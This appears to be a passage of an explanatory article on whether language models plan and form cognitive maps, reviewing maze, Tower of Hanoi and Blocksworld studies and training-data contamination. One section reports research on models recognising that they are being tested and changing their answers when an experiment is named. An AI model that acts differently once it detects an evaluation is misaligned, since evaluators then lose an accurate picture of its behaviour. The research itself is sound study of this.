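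Momennejad and colleagues built such questions on six different graphs, or networks of connections. The connected items could be rooms, people who know each other, or objects. Some graphs were small and simple, like the six rooms. Others were community graphs, in which items form tight clusters with few links between clusters. They ran each question at three levels of randomness, 30 times per level for OpenAI's models and once per level for the others. The table gives average scores for four of the stronger models, where 1 is perfect. One of these models, text-davinci-003, is a later version of GPT-3.

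| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
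| Transition revaluation with uncertain transitions | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

In policy revaluation, the rewards change so that the model needs a new policy, or rule for what to do in each place. All four models did badly on this task.

These averages are rough. Most have a spread of around 0.4, and they pool questions with different odds of a lucky guess. In the six-room maze, a model that picks a door at random is right half the time. Text-davinci-003 scored far better on goals three steps away than on goals two steps away, which suggests that the rows differ in more than distance. Consistent with this, the statistical analysis showed that the graph used in a question accounted for more of the variation in scores than the language model that answered it.

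Models struggled most with the community graphs. GPT-4 could list which rooms connected directly, but when using those connections to find a route, it sometimes invented connections, took needlessly long paths or went in loops. When asked for the shortest path to a place in the neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at the lowest level of randomness and succeeded no more than 10% of the time at the higher ones. The number of places doesn't fully explain this difficulty, because models often did worse on a graph with 15 places in three dense clusters than on one with 16 places and better links between its clusters.

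Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no planning ability "out of the box". They suspect that the models succeeded on the small graphs because the text already spelled out every complete route, so the model only had to change one step of a route it had read. For the community graphs, the text gave only single connections, which the model had to combine into routes itself. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but a planner with limited capacity would also do better on small graphs, so the pattern doesn't rule out planning.

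GPT-4's scores also varied considerably between laboratories. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) tested it on several similar tasks. It solved 31% of reward revaluation problems without worked examples and 54% when prompted to reason step by step, compared with the average of 0.67 in CogEval. On the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 alone solved 11% of the problems. A program that called the model repeatedly for separate jobs, such as breaking up the task and checking moves, solved 74%. It is debatable whether that second figure should count as the language model's score.

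### Why GPT-4 looked like a planner in one study and not in the other

GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and Claude 1 appear in both CogBench and CogEval, so differences between models can't fully explain the different results. The versions may not have been identical, though, because companies update models under the same name. The studies also use different standards. CogBench compares a tendency in the model's choices with the same tendency in people, who are far from perfect planners. CogEval compares answers with the correct answer and includes no human participants. Nobody knows how well people would navigate a community graph described in a page of text. GPT-4 could easily be more model-based than the average person on the two-step task and still fail to navigate the graph.

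The tasks also differ in how far ahead a subject must look. To produce the pattern of choices expected of a planner on the two-step task, a subject needs to know which ship usually goes to which planet and roughly how often each planet has been giving rewards, and then gives a one-word answer. On a community graph, the subject has to choose a chain of connections from many possible ones, and a single invented link makes the route invalid.

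CogEval's results give some idea of which difference matters. Uncertain transitions, on which the two-step task depends, don't seem to be the problem. GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and Claude 1 all scored higher on transition revaluation with uncertain transitions than without them. Distance looks more important, at least for GPT-4, which had trouble combining steps that it could easily take one at a time. It reached one-step goals 99% of the time. If it had made mistakes independently and at the same rate at each step, it would have reached three-step goals about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), but it reached them only 55% of the time. The comparison is approximate because the mix of graphs may have differed between distances, but the gap is large.

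Finally, Coda-Forno and colleagues base their conclusions on an average over many choices, while Momennejad and colleagues put most weight on inconsistency. They argue that a system that understands the map should not invent a door or walk in circles. A subject that plans on 60% of occasions and guesses on the rest would have a clearly positive model-basedness score, but would also make enough senseless errors to fail CogEval's standard.

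These differences are enough to produce the conflict even if neither group made a mistake. Showing that they did produce it would take another experiment, such as one that starts from the two-step task and adds places, steps and dense clusters one at a time, and nobody seems to have run one.

### Mazes and towers since 2024

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Tolman's shortcut experiments. Each model first received a walkthrough of an environment that reached the goal by a roundabout route. The model then had to reach the goal itself, receiving a new view of its surroundings after each action. A shorter route, not shown in the walkthrough, was always available. A score of 100 means that the model always reached the goal by the shortest route.

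When the views were small maps made of text characters, GPT-4o scored 26.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0. With first-person pictures, which are closer to what a rat would see, they scored 6.4 and 0. Both models scored above 95% on a separate task of finding symbols in a grid of text, so they could evidently read such grids.

In another test from the same study, the walkthrough took the shortest route and the model only had to retrace it. With text maps, GPT-4o scored 27.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.5, hardly better than on shortcuts. Tolman's rats, by contrast, had learned to run the old route before he blocked it. If a model can't follow a route it has just seen, its failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that it can't infer one. The models also did poorly when they could see the whole maze and had 250 moves to get through it. GPT-4o completed 21.5% of the text mazes and Claude 3.5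 Sonnet 10%.

Later systems can do much better in at least some simple environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigating a grid had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. It succeeded every time. In another version, an object that looked like part of the goal but earned nothing still influenced where the model went. The study suggests this happened because the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in a game.

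The Tower of Hanoi has received the most attention recently. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models that produce written reasoning, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on it and eight other puzzles. The models were highly accurate on easy versions, but their accuracy fell abruptly as the puzzles got harder, often by more than half. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) places this drop at roughly seven to eight discs on the Tower of Hanoi for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1.

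Utsho and colleagues expected a system that really reasons to get worse gradually, so they treat the abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching. Their own arithmetic points to a simpler possibility. If a solver gets each of the 2^n − 1 moves in an n-disc puzzle right with probability p, it completes the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2^n − 1).

If the chance of making each move correctly is p = 0.99, the chance of finishing without an error is 73% for five discs, 28% for seven and 8% for eight. A small, constant error rate would therefore produce a sudden collapse at about the size where the 2025 study found one. Since a simple rule solves the standard puzzle, a long solution mostly tests whether the solver can keep applying that rule without error.

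Some researchers look for a cognitive map inside the network as well as in its answers. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relationships that the text did not mention. These models mostly stored relationships as links between pairs of items, rather than in one overall layout, and combined the links when a question required it. This resembles the CogEval results, in which GPT-4 got single connections right but struggled to combine them, though the newer models could evidently combine them on these tasks. Inferring relationships still falls short of planning, which also requires choosing actions to reach a goal.

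In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small models from scratch on routes through grids. The model that learned from random wandering developed a map-like representation of position, but those that learned to produce shortest paths did not and kept relying on the sequence of directions they had taken.

### The missing tests of current models

Nobody seems to have published a repetition of CogBench's two-step experiment or CogEval's revaluation questions with models from 2025 or 2026. Models have changed so much that GPT-4's scores are no guide to how a current model would do on either.

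The two-step task appears in recent work on language models, but usually with people as the subjects. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) and *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) use language models to help find better mathematical descriptions of how people choose in the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes whether Centaur, a language model trained to predict such choices, processes the task as people do.

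*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of people and language models, collected 258 human experiments and ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on them. It focused on commonsense reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, and measured how closely the models' answers matched people's. It doesn't fill the gap, because a high score would mean that a model answers like a person, not necessarily that it plans.

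No one seems to have published results for language models on outcome devaluation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how one might run the task. The experimenter would train an agent through the consequences of its actions, then devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has any value. Because a system could solve such a simple task in many ways, the paper also proposes intervening on the agent itself instead of relying on its choices alone.

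## Have the models already read about the tests?

The training text of a current language model probably includes descriptions of the two-step task. Psychologists designed the original tasks for subjects who had not read about them. An experimenter with rats also knows how much they have explored the maze or pressed the lever. Few people outside the companies that train commercial models can be as sure what the training text included. It could contain the answers to a test, a description of the experiment, or a method for solving any problem of that type. Each of these has a different effect on what can be inferred about planning from a model's choices.

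### Answers, experiments and methods

Item contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a test's exact questions or answers. The Tower of London has so few possible problems that a single web page could list the solution to every one. If a model recalls a solution from such a page, its answer is not evidence of whether it can plan. The damage is limited, though, because an experimenter can discard the exposed problems and write new ones.

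Paradigm contamination occurs when training data include descriptions of a kind of experiment, its logic and its usual result. Writing new problems doesn't remove it. The two-step task is especially exposed because articles about it explain how a planner should behave. Binz and Schulz write that, under model-based learning, treasure after a rare trip should make the same choice of ship less likely next time. Coda-Forno and colleagues also describe which choices count as model-based. From text like this, a model could learn to switch ships after treasure on a rare trip or junk on a common one, and otherwise to stay. It could follow this rule without estimating what either planet is worth or predicting where a ship will go next, and still produce the planner's pattern of staying and switching, whatever the planets are called and wherever the treasure is found.

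A model may also know a general solution method, such as the rule that solves the Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disc on every other turn. Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, can be solved by the even simpler method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Both methods work on new problems, so a model can solve problems it has never seen without looking ahead.

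If a model has read that it should follow each option to its possible outcomes, weight them by their probabilities and compare the totals, and it then does so, it is planning, just as people plan with methods they learned from books and teachers. Having read about a method weakens the inference from good performance to planning when the method makes it unnecessary to work out consequences.

Researchers usually respond to contamination by having a program generate fresh trials. Binz and Schulz turned to such tasks because GPT-3's training data might have included the famous puzzles they had started with. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with ten experiments from psychology and economics that AI agents complete in a web browser. In tasks with random stimuli, the stimuli change each session, so there is no fixed set to memorise. Fernandez and colleagues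 accept that an agent may have been trained on descriptions of the experiments, but point out that it must still operate a web page and respond before any deadline. The agents did rely on what they saw, since their scores on four of the tasks fell by between 31% and 53% without screenshots.

That is a good reply to the suspicion that an agent could complete an experiment from memory alone, but an agent could still use a remembered rule. In a two-step task on a web page, it would have to look at the screen to see where its ship had landed, and could then apply the rule to what it saw.

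Training on old test items can also raise a model's scores on new ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents of test questions. They found at least one for every problem in a well-known set of programming exercises and for 76% of the problems in a set from programming competitions. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

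Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions, and by about as much on the other half. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions had almost no effect. Its scores did not rise on a related test of detective stories, although it scored close to chance on that test. The model had apparently learned to answer one type of question. Similarly, if a program always generates the same type of maze, training on some of its mazes could raise a model's scores on the others.

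It is hard to say how different a task must be before it counts as new. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical article about whether language models have minds, grants that a minor variation on a familiar task may still be contaminated, but adds that even human creativity relies heavily on reworking earlier material. A test that required subjects to have no relevant experience would exclude people too. A planning test only needs to ensure that the model cannot find the right choice from what it has read without working out the consequences of possible actions.

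### What CogEval's check rules out

Momennejad and colleagues took contamination more seriously than most. They based their prompts on experiments that contained no text, and they avoided two public sets of test questions old enough to have entered GPT-4's training data. They also gave GPT-4 a reference to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map. GPT-4 failed, and they concluded that there was little or no chance that the training data contained their prompts.

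This is reasonable evidence against one form of item contamination. If GPT-4 had stored the maps together with the papers they came from, it might well have retrieved them when given the citation. But what a person or a model can retrieve depends on the cue. Someone who has read hundreds of articles may not remember what the second figure of a given article shows, yet still recognise the experiment at once from a description. GPT-4 was given a citation in the check and a description in the test, so its failure on the check doesn't show that the task was unfamiliar.

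Showing participants pictures in the original experiments also gives less protection against prior exposure than it seems, because researchers still report the experiments in prose. An article on revaluation will normally describe which states lead where, and explain that a subject with a cognitive map should change its choice when the reward moves. The six-room question also resembles text outside psychology, such as adventure games with rooms and treasure chests, or exercises on finding the shortest path through a network. GPT-4 could have learned from all of this text and still failed the check.

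A stronger check would show the model one of the prompts and ask what kind of experiment it came from. Asking for the paper's title would be too demanding, since a psychology student could recognise the two-step task and know how a planner behaves in it without being able to name the article by Daw and colleagues.

The weaknesses of the original check barely weaken CogEval's main conclusion, because prior exposure should usually raise scores and Momennejad and colleagues reported failures. Exposure is a concern mainly for the models' successes on small mazes, which the researchers already suspected depended on routes spelled out in the text. It is a bigger problem for anyone who repeats the experiment today, because Momennejad and colleagues put all their prompts online in 2023, and a model trained since then could have read the exact questions.

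### Familiar problems in disguise

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized a famous problem by altering the problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Binz and Schulz did this with several puzzles that GPT-3 had answered much as people do. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the tempting wrong answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. They changed the text to say that the bat costs a dollar more than the bat, which makes no sense, and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. In another, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and 85% are green. GPT-3 put the chance that a taxi in an accident was black at 20%, although none of the taxis are black. GPT-3 seems to have answered the familiar puzzles, or something close to them, instead of the altered ones.

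Vazquez (2023) disguised the Tower of Hanoi in *Artificial Neuropsychology*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved the ordinary three-disc puzzle in the minimum seven moves on all three attempts. In the disguised version, a crane moves filtering platforms of weights 1, 2 and 3 between three holes in the ground, and the solver has to supply a village with clean water while using as little energy as possible. The stacking rule is also looser. A platform breaks the one beneath it only if it is more than twice as heavy, so platform 2 can rest on platform 1. The puzzle can therefore be solved in five moves: platform 1 goes to the middle hole, platform 2 goes on top of it, platform 3 goes to the last hole, and then platform 2 and finally platform 1 are stacked on platform 3.

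The models tried the Tower of Hanoi procedure anyway. GPT-4 solved the puzzle in seven moves on every attempt, two more than necessary. After a hint that this was not the Tower of Hanoi, it gave four-move answers that broke a platform every time. Five experienced programmers, without the hint, averaged 6.4 moves and broke no platforms.

Three attempts per condition is very few, and the new story changes the goal as well as the names, so something other than the disguise may have made the solutions worse. But the looser rule gives this test an advantage over simple renaming, because the memorised method and looking ahead now lead to different answers. GPT-4's seven-move solution matches the memorised method. The programmers also tended to miss the five-move solution, so language models are not alone in sticking to a known method.

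Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces its words. In the version printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the solver can "attack" an object or "feast" one object from another, and may attack only when "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave models 600 small problems in both versions. GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary words and one with the replacements. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to produce written reasoning, solved 587 with the ordinary words and 317 with the replacements. A conventional planning program solved all 600 in both versions, because it does not use the meanings of the words.

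Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the misleading wording might by then be in the training data, so they replaced it with random strings. o1-preview solved 224 of the resulting problems. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how thoroughly a model could once fail when the words were changed, even if it did passably on the same problems in ordinary language.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made a much harder comparison. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and tasks such as running a lift or delivering packages. The largest Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and a program checked whether its plan worked.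 In the scrambled version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties. The table gives the number of problems solved. LAMA is a conventional planning program.

| Solver | Normal names | Scrambled names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0% |

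GPT-5 matches LAMA with normal names but falls well behind it with scrambled ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of these models, beats LAMA with both.

Scrambling the names in a problem leaves its structure unchanged, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified the original domain anyway. It recognised Sokoban, for instance, from the way objects push one another around a grid. The model consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. With scrambled names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recalling familiar puzzles, the drop should have been larger in the domains it did not recognise. The model may sometimes recognise a domain without writing so, but this is good evidence that it doesn't need to recognise a familiar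 puzzle to solve a scrambled problem.

The result is weaker evidence about how the model solved the problems. In Blocksworld, its reasoning often followed the standard method of putting every block on the table first. That method was enough because any working plan counted as a solution, however long, so the model did not have to compare plans.

### Does a drop prove recall?

A model that does worse with scrambled names may have been relying on recall, or it may find the problem harder to read. People find disguised material harder even when they have nothing to recall. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), people correctly predicted the output of computer programs 40.46% of the time with the original code, about 38% with misleading names, and 31.09% when both the names and the order of the program's steps were changed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans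 Do?* (2026) compared language models with people on disguised code and found that the models' accuracy generally fell too.

People gave about 6% fewer correct answers when the names were misleading, and GPT-5 gave 26% fewer when the names were scrambled. The two tasks are too different for us to attribute the gap between these drops to recall.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) shows the effect of scrambling more clearly. The experimenters renamed the terms in 35 games in three ways and asked models to work out the state of each game several moves ahead. Performance fell only mildly. Ordinary dictionary words did the most harm, followed by neutral placeholders such as "term1" and then random strings. All three remove the original words, so if the harm came from lost recall, they should have hurt performance about equally.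 The ranking looks more like interference from words whose everyday meaning conflicts with the rules. On Blocksworld, o1-preview showed the opposite order, doing worse with random strings than with misleading words, but Valmeekam and colleagues had also changed the prompt format.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on scrambled problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, which fits the idea that scrambled text takes more effort to keep track of. But when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary words, it still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% in the original wording. The key should have helped more if reading were the only obstacle, although using it is also extra work.

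The reply about readability is therefore largely right. A drop shows that the names mattered, but not why. Names can even help a subject plan. Someone who reads that a package is in a lorry knows, before studying the rules, that it will move with the lorry. The absence of a drop is more informative, because a model that does equally well with scrambled names can't have depended on the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to doing so. To measure how much of a drop comes from scrambled names being harder to read, researchers could also scramble a newly invented puzzle, which no model could recall, and compare the two drops.

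### When a model recognises the experiment

A model might also recognise that it is in an experiment and then behave as it has read that subjects behave. Language models are fairly good at recognising tests in general. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked them which was which. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

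Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. A model also can't infer which spaceship to take just from knowing that the task is a test. For a hint about that, it would have to recognise the particular experiment and recall how subjects behave in it.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, examined this with classic experiments from outside planning. In Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose gave language models a written version and varied whether the instructions named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in none of 120 trials when the instructions didn't name the experiment,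 but in 83.3% when they did, more than twice the human rate. It would state the correct answer and then side with the group. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed under either set of instructions.

Bose found something similar for the framing effect, which is people's tendency to choose a safe option when the wording stresses gains and to gamble when it stresses losses. Bose measured how much more often the subject chose the safe option under the gain wording, and people score about 0.50. gpt-oss-120B scored almost zero without the name, but with it scored 0.62 on the textbook scenario and 0.79 on an invented one. If the model had only memorised the textbook result, the effect should have been larger on the textbook scenario. Bose suggests that the model may have learned that framing experiments produce a gap between gains and losses, and can reproduce that gap with new material.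 The comparison uses only one scenario of each kind, but if Bose is right, fresh trials would not remove this kind of paradigm contamination.

Training on written descriptions alone can produce this sort of behaviour. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, with no examples of their replies. When prompted to reply as one of the chatbots, the models could respond as described, and larger models did so more accurately.

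Articles about the two-step task describe both an ideal planner and typical people, who mix planning with habit, so a model that had read them could imitate either. GPT-4's score on CogBench, well above the human average, is equally consistent with imitating the ideal planner and with real planning.

Bose's results also give some reason to doubt that recognition alone changes the models' answers much. Without the name, all three models ignored the group even on the textbook version of the task. Either they failed to recognise one of the most famous experiments in psychology, or they recognised it and still did not conform. The name may also have worked as an instruction, since a model that reads "conformity experiment" can guess what to do. Bose has not yet tried a false label, such as calling the line task a study of some other bias, which would help separate these explanations. Naming the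 experiment did not change some effects. For example, the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it, stayed at or near zero with or without the name.

CogEval's six-room question does not name an experiment, so on this evidence it is unlikely to prompt a model to repeat a pattern it has read about. The two-step task would be easy to check by naming the experiment in half of the sessions. If the model's choices looked more like a planner's in those sessions, some of the score would reflect what the model had read about planners.

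## What changes when trial-and-error learning is written out as text?

Even a language model that had never read about maze experiments would face a different task from Tolman's rats. A rat learns a maze by running through it, while the model usually receives an experimenter's written description. The amount of planning left for the model depends on what that description includes.

### Tolman's maze as a paragraph

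Tolman's sunburst maze tested whether rats could find a new path to food after the experimenters blocked the usual runway. In the style of CogEval's six-room question, this might become:

> You start on a round platform. A runway leads from the platform to corner A, then to corner B, and then to a box of food. You make this trip five times. On your next visit, a gate blocks the runway, and 18 new paths lead away from the platform. Path 6 goes straight to the place where you found the food. Which path do you take?

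A reader can find the answer, Path 6, without understanding anything about the runway. The table compares the rat's task with the reader's.

| What the rat had to do | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Learn where the runway leads by running along it | The order of the corners, in one sentence |
| Keep track of the food's direction through several turns | No need to track it, because the text gives the path that goes there |
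| Remember the layout until the test | A description that stays in view |
| Work out which of 18 unfamiliar paths leads towards the food | The number of the right path |

CogEval's own shortcut question is similar. After the six-room story, Momennejad and colleagues tell the model that a new door in the lobby leads to room 7, and that room 7 leads directly to room 6, where the chest with $50 is. The model doesn't have to infer that there is a shortcut or where it goes. The question also asks only which room leads to the most money, and the old route through room 2 ends at the same chest, so the model has little reason to prefer the shortcut.

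An experimenter could make the paragraph harder by giving measurements instead of saying where Path 6 goes. Suppose the runway goes 3 metres north and then 4 metres east. The food is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres from the platform, at arctan(4/3) ≈ 53° east of north. If the text lists the direction of every new path, the model can work out which one points most nearly towards the food. This version requires inference, but it is a trigonometry exercise with exact figures. The rat had to estimate the distances and angles from its own movements, which may well have been the hardest part.

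The rats could also gather information during the test. Duvelle and Grieves quote the original report, in which no rat chose a path before going around the edge of the platform and tentatively exploring more than one other path. A model that answers a single question can't explore before it chooses.

The latent learning experiment is even harder to convert to text, because its evidence is a change in the rats' behavior over days. An experimenter could tell the model that it has wandered through a maze for ten days without food, but this would give it nothing to learn from. Describing the maze's layout instead would give the model what the rats were supposed to have learned by wandering.

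A description also reduces the load on memory. A rat at a junction has to remember what lies beyond it, whereas a language model can refer to everything in the prompt as it writes its answer. In the written two-step task, the model does have to learn the rewards from trial to trial, but the transcript lists every earlier trip and its result. A person doing the task has to remember roughly how good each planet has been lately.

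Text usually names the places it describes. A rat in Tolman and Honzik's maze of 14 T-shaped units had to work out which unit it had reached. Telling places apart can be a large part of learning a map. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) describes networks that learned from random walks through simulated rooms in which different places looked the same. Some of their maps merged places that had identical neighbours, and so included shortcuts that did not exist in the rooms. A model that reads about "room 3" and "room 4" can't easily make this mistake.

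Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge that a description of a small maze may spell out every route. When the doors change in the six-room story, the model only has to replace room 5 with room 6 in the route room 1 → room 3 → room 5.

### People choose differently when they read the odds

Presenting the same problem in words can also change what people do. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money. The table shows three of the six problems.

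| Choice | Took the first option after reading the odds | Took the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points with a chance of 80%, or 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 32 points with a chance of 10%, or 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 32 points with a chance of 2.5%, or 3 points with a chance of 25% | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. Students who read the odds chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while students who sampled chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little.

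Part of the reason is that people sampled very little, with a median of 15 presses per problem. In 78% of cases they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. People also seem to have relied more on their later samples. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

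Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's argument that they do, and looks for an effect beyond sampling error. Both possibilities matter when a task is ported to a language model. If small samples are responsible, a written description gives the model more accurate knowledge than a rat or person would have gained by trial and error. If people also weigh their own experience differently from what they read, the format changes how they use the same knowledge.

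These gambles involve a single choice and no planning, so the 36-point gap can't be applied to mazes. But the gap is large, given that both groups were students who faced the same options. When a model that read about a maze scores differently from people who learned a maze by moving through it, the format could explain some of the difference. Comparing models with animals is even harder because, as Hertwig and colleagues point out, all of an animal's decisions are from experience.

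### Did CogEval deal with the difference?

Momennejad and colleagues note that people in the original experiments learned gradually, one state at a time, and took the test only after showing signs of learning. They therefore gave the models a written description of the environment's structure, and they believe this "sufficiently addresses" the difference.

There is a good argument for their view. If people take the test only once they know the layout, then describing the layout to a model gives it the same starting point. Momennejad and colleagues also have some evidence that the models had taken in the description, since the models could list which rooms connected. The models' failures to find routes through the community graphs are therefore more informative than a rat's failure to find a shortcut, because the rat may not have learned the maze.

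The argument works less well for revaluation, where the result depends on how the subject learned. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the human procedure. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. In a separate phase, they saw the sequences again from the second picture on, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. They then chose between the two first pictures, which they had not seen since the change.

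People have particular difficulty when the connections between states change. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, a learner that stores which states usually follow each starting point (a successor representation) should have this difficulty, because the stored record becomes outdated. The difficulty reflects something people built up while learning.

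A model that reads the maze in one prompt has no such period of learning, so the same pattern of results would need another explanation. Like people, GPT-4 scored lower when the connections changed than when the rewards did, though only slightly. But CogEval's reward question changes one amount of money, while its transition question changes two doors, so the transition question could be harder for any reader. Text-davinci-003 and Claude 1 scored lower when the rewards changed instead.

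Momennejad and colleagues also chose the human experiments partly because their construct validity was already established. But it was established for people who had learned the environment from experience, and it doesn't automatically transfer to a model that reads a description of it. A written description is enough to test whether a model can find a route through a layout it has been given, but not whether it forms a cognitive map as people do or whether its pattern of errors has the same cause as theirs.

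### One maze in two formats

If a text description simply gave the model the maze's layout, its format should not matter much. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested this with SpatialBench, a set of maze tasks. They gave four models 50 generated mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, in two formats. One was a list of connected cells, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", and the other was a grid of characters, with "#" for a wall and a dot for an open space. In both formats, the model had to answer with the coordinates of every cell along the path. The table gives the percentage of 5×5 mazes that each model solved, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

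| Model | List, no instruction | Grid, no instruction | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |

With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86% on the list but 34% on the grid, and on 7×7 mazes it scored 80% and 16%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust model of space.

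The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The list gives every cell's coordinates, which the answer requires, and states every open connection. With the grid, the model has to count rows and columns and work out which cells touch. A model could be good at finding routes but bad at this conversion. Most people would probably find the grid easier because they could trace a path with a finger, so switching from the list to the grid might raise a person's score and lower a model's.

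The gap also depends on the instructions. Without the instruction to reason, Gemini did better on the grid (34%) than on the list (8%). GPT-5-mini did about equally well on both formats with or without it. The instruction included a suggestion to consider different routes, which is a hint about strategy. Some valid routes may have been marked wrong, because the mazes contained loops and an answer had to match the stored solution exactly. That probably lowered scores in both formats and is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points.

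Another part of the study shows how keeping the maze in view changes what a test measures. Li and colleagues asked models four questions in a row about distances in the same maze, and the last repeated the first. Gemini usually worked through the whole search again, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier answer. Li and colleagues take repeated searching as a sign that a model does not build up knowledge of the maze. But searching again was sensible, because the maze was still in view and, at every maze size, Gemini answered the repeated question correctly more often than the first time. The question would reveal more about a subject's map if the maze were out of sight.

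### Putting the learning back

A few researchers have trained models to learn a layout from a route, written as a sequence of steps. Baumgartner and colleagues used 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They generated a million 4×4 grids in which each place had an arbitrary two-letter name. Because the names varied, a model could not memorise one maze and had to learn the layout from the route in its prompt. It got better at this with training.

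They trained three models:

- The wandering model read random walks of 120 steps and learned to predict the next valid step, rather like a rat exploring without food.
- The route model read a walk that visited all 16 places once, and learned to produce the shortest path between two of them.
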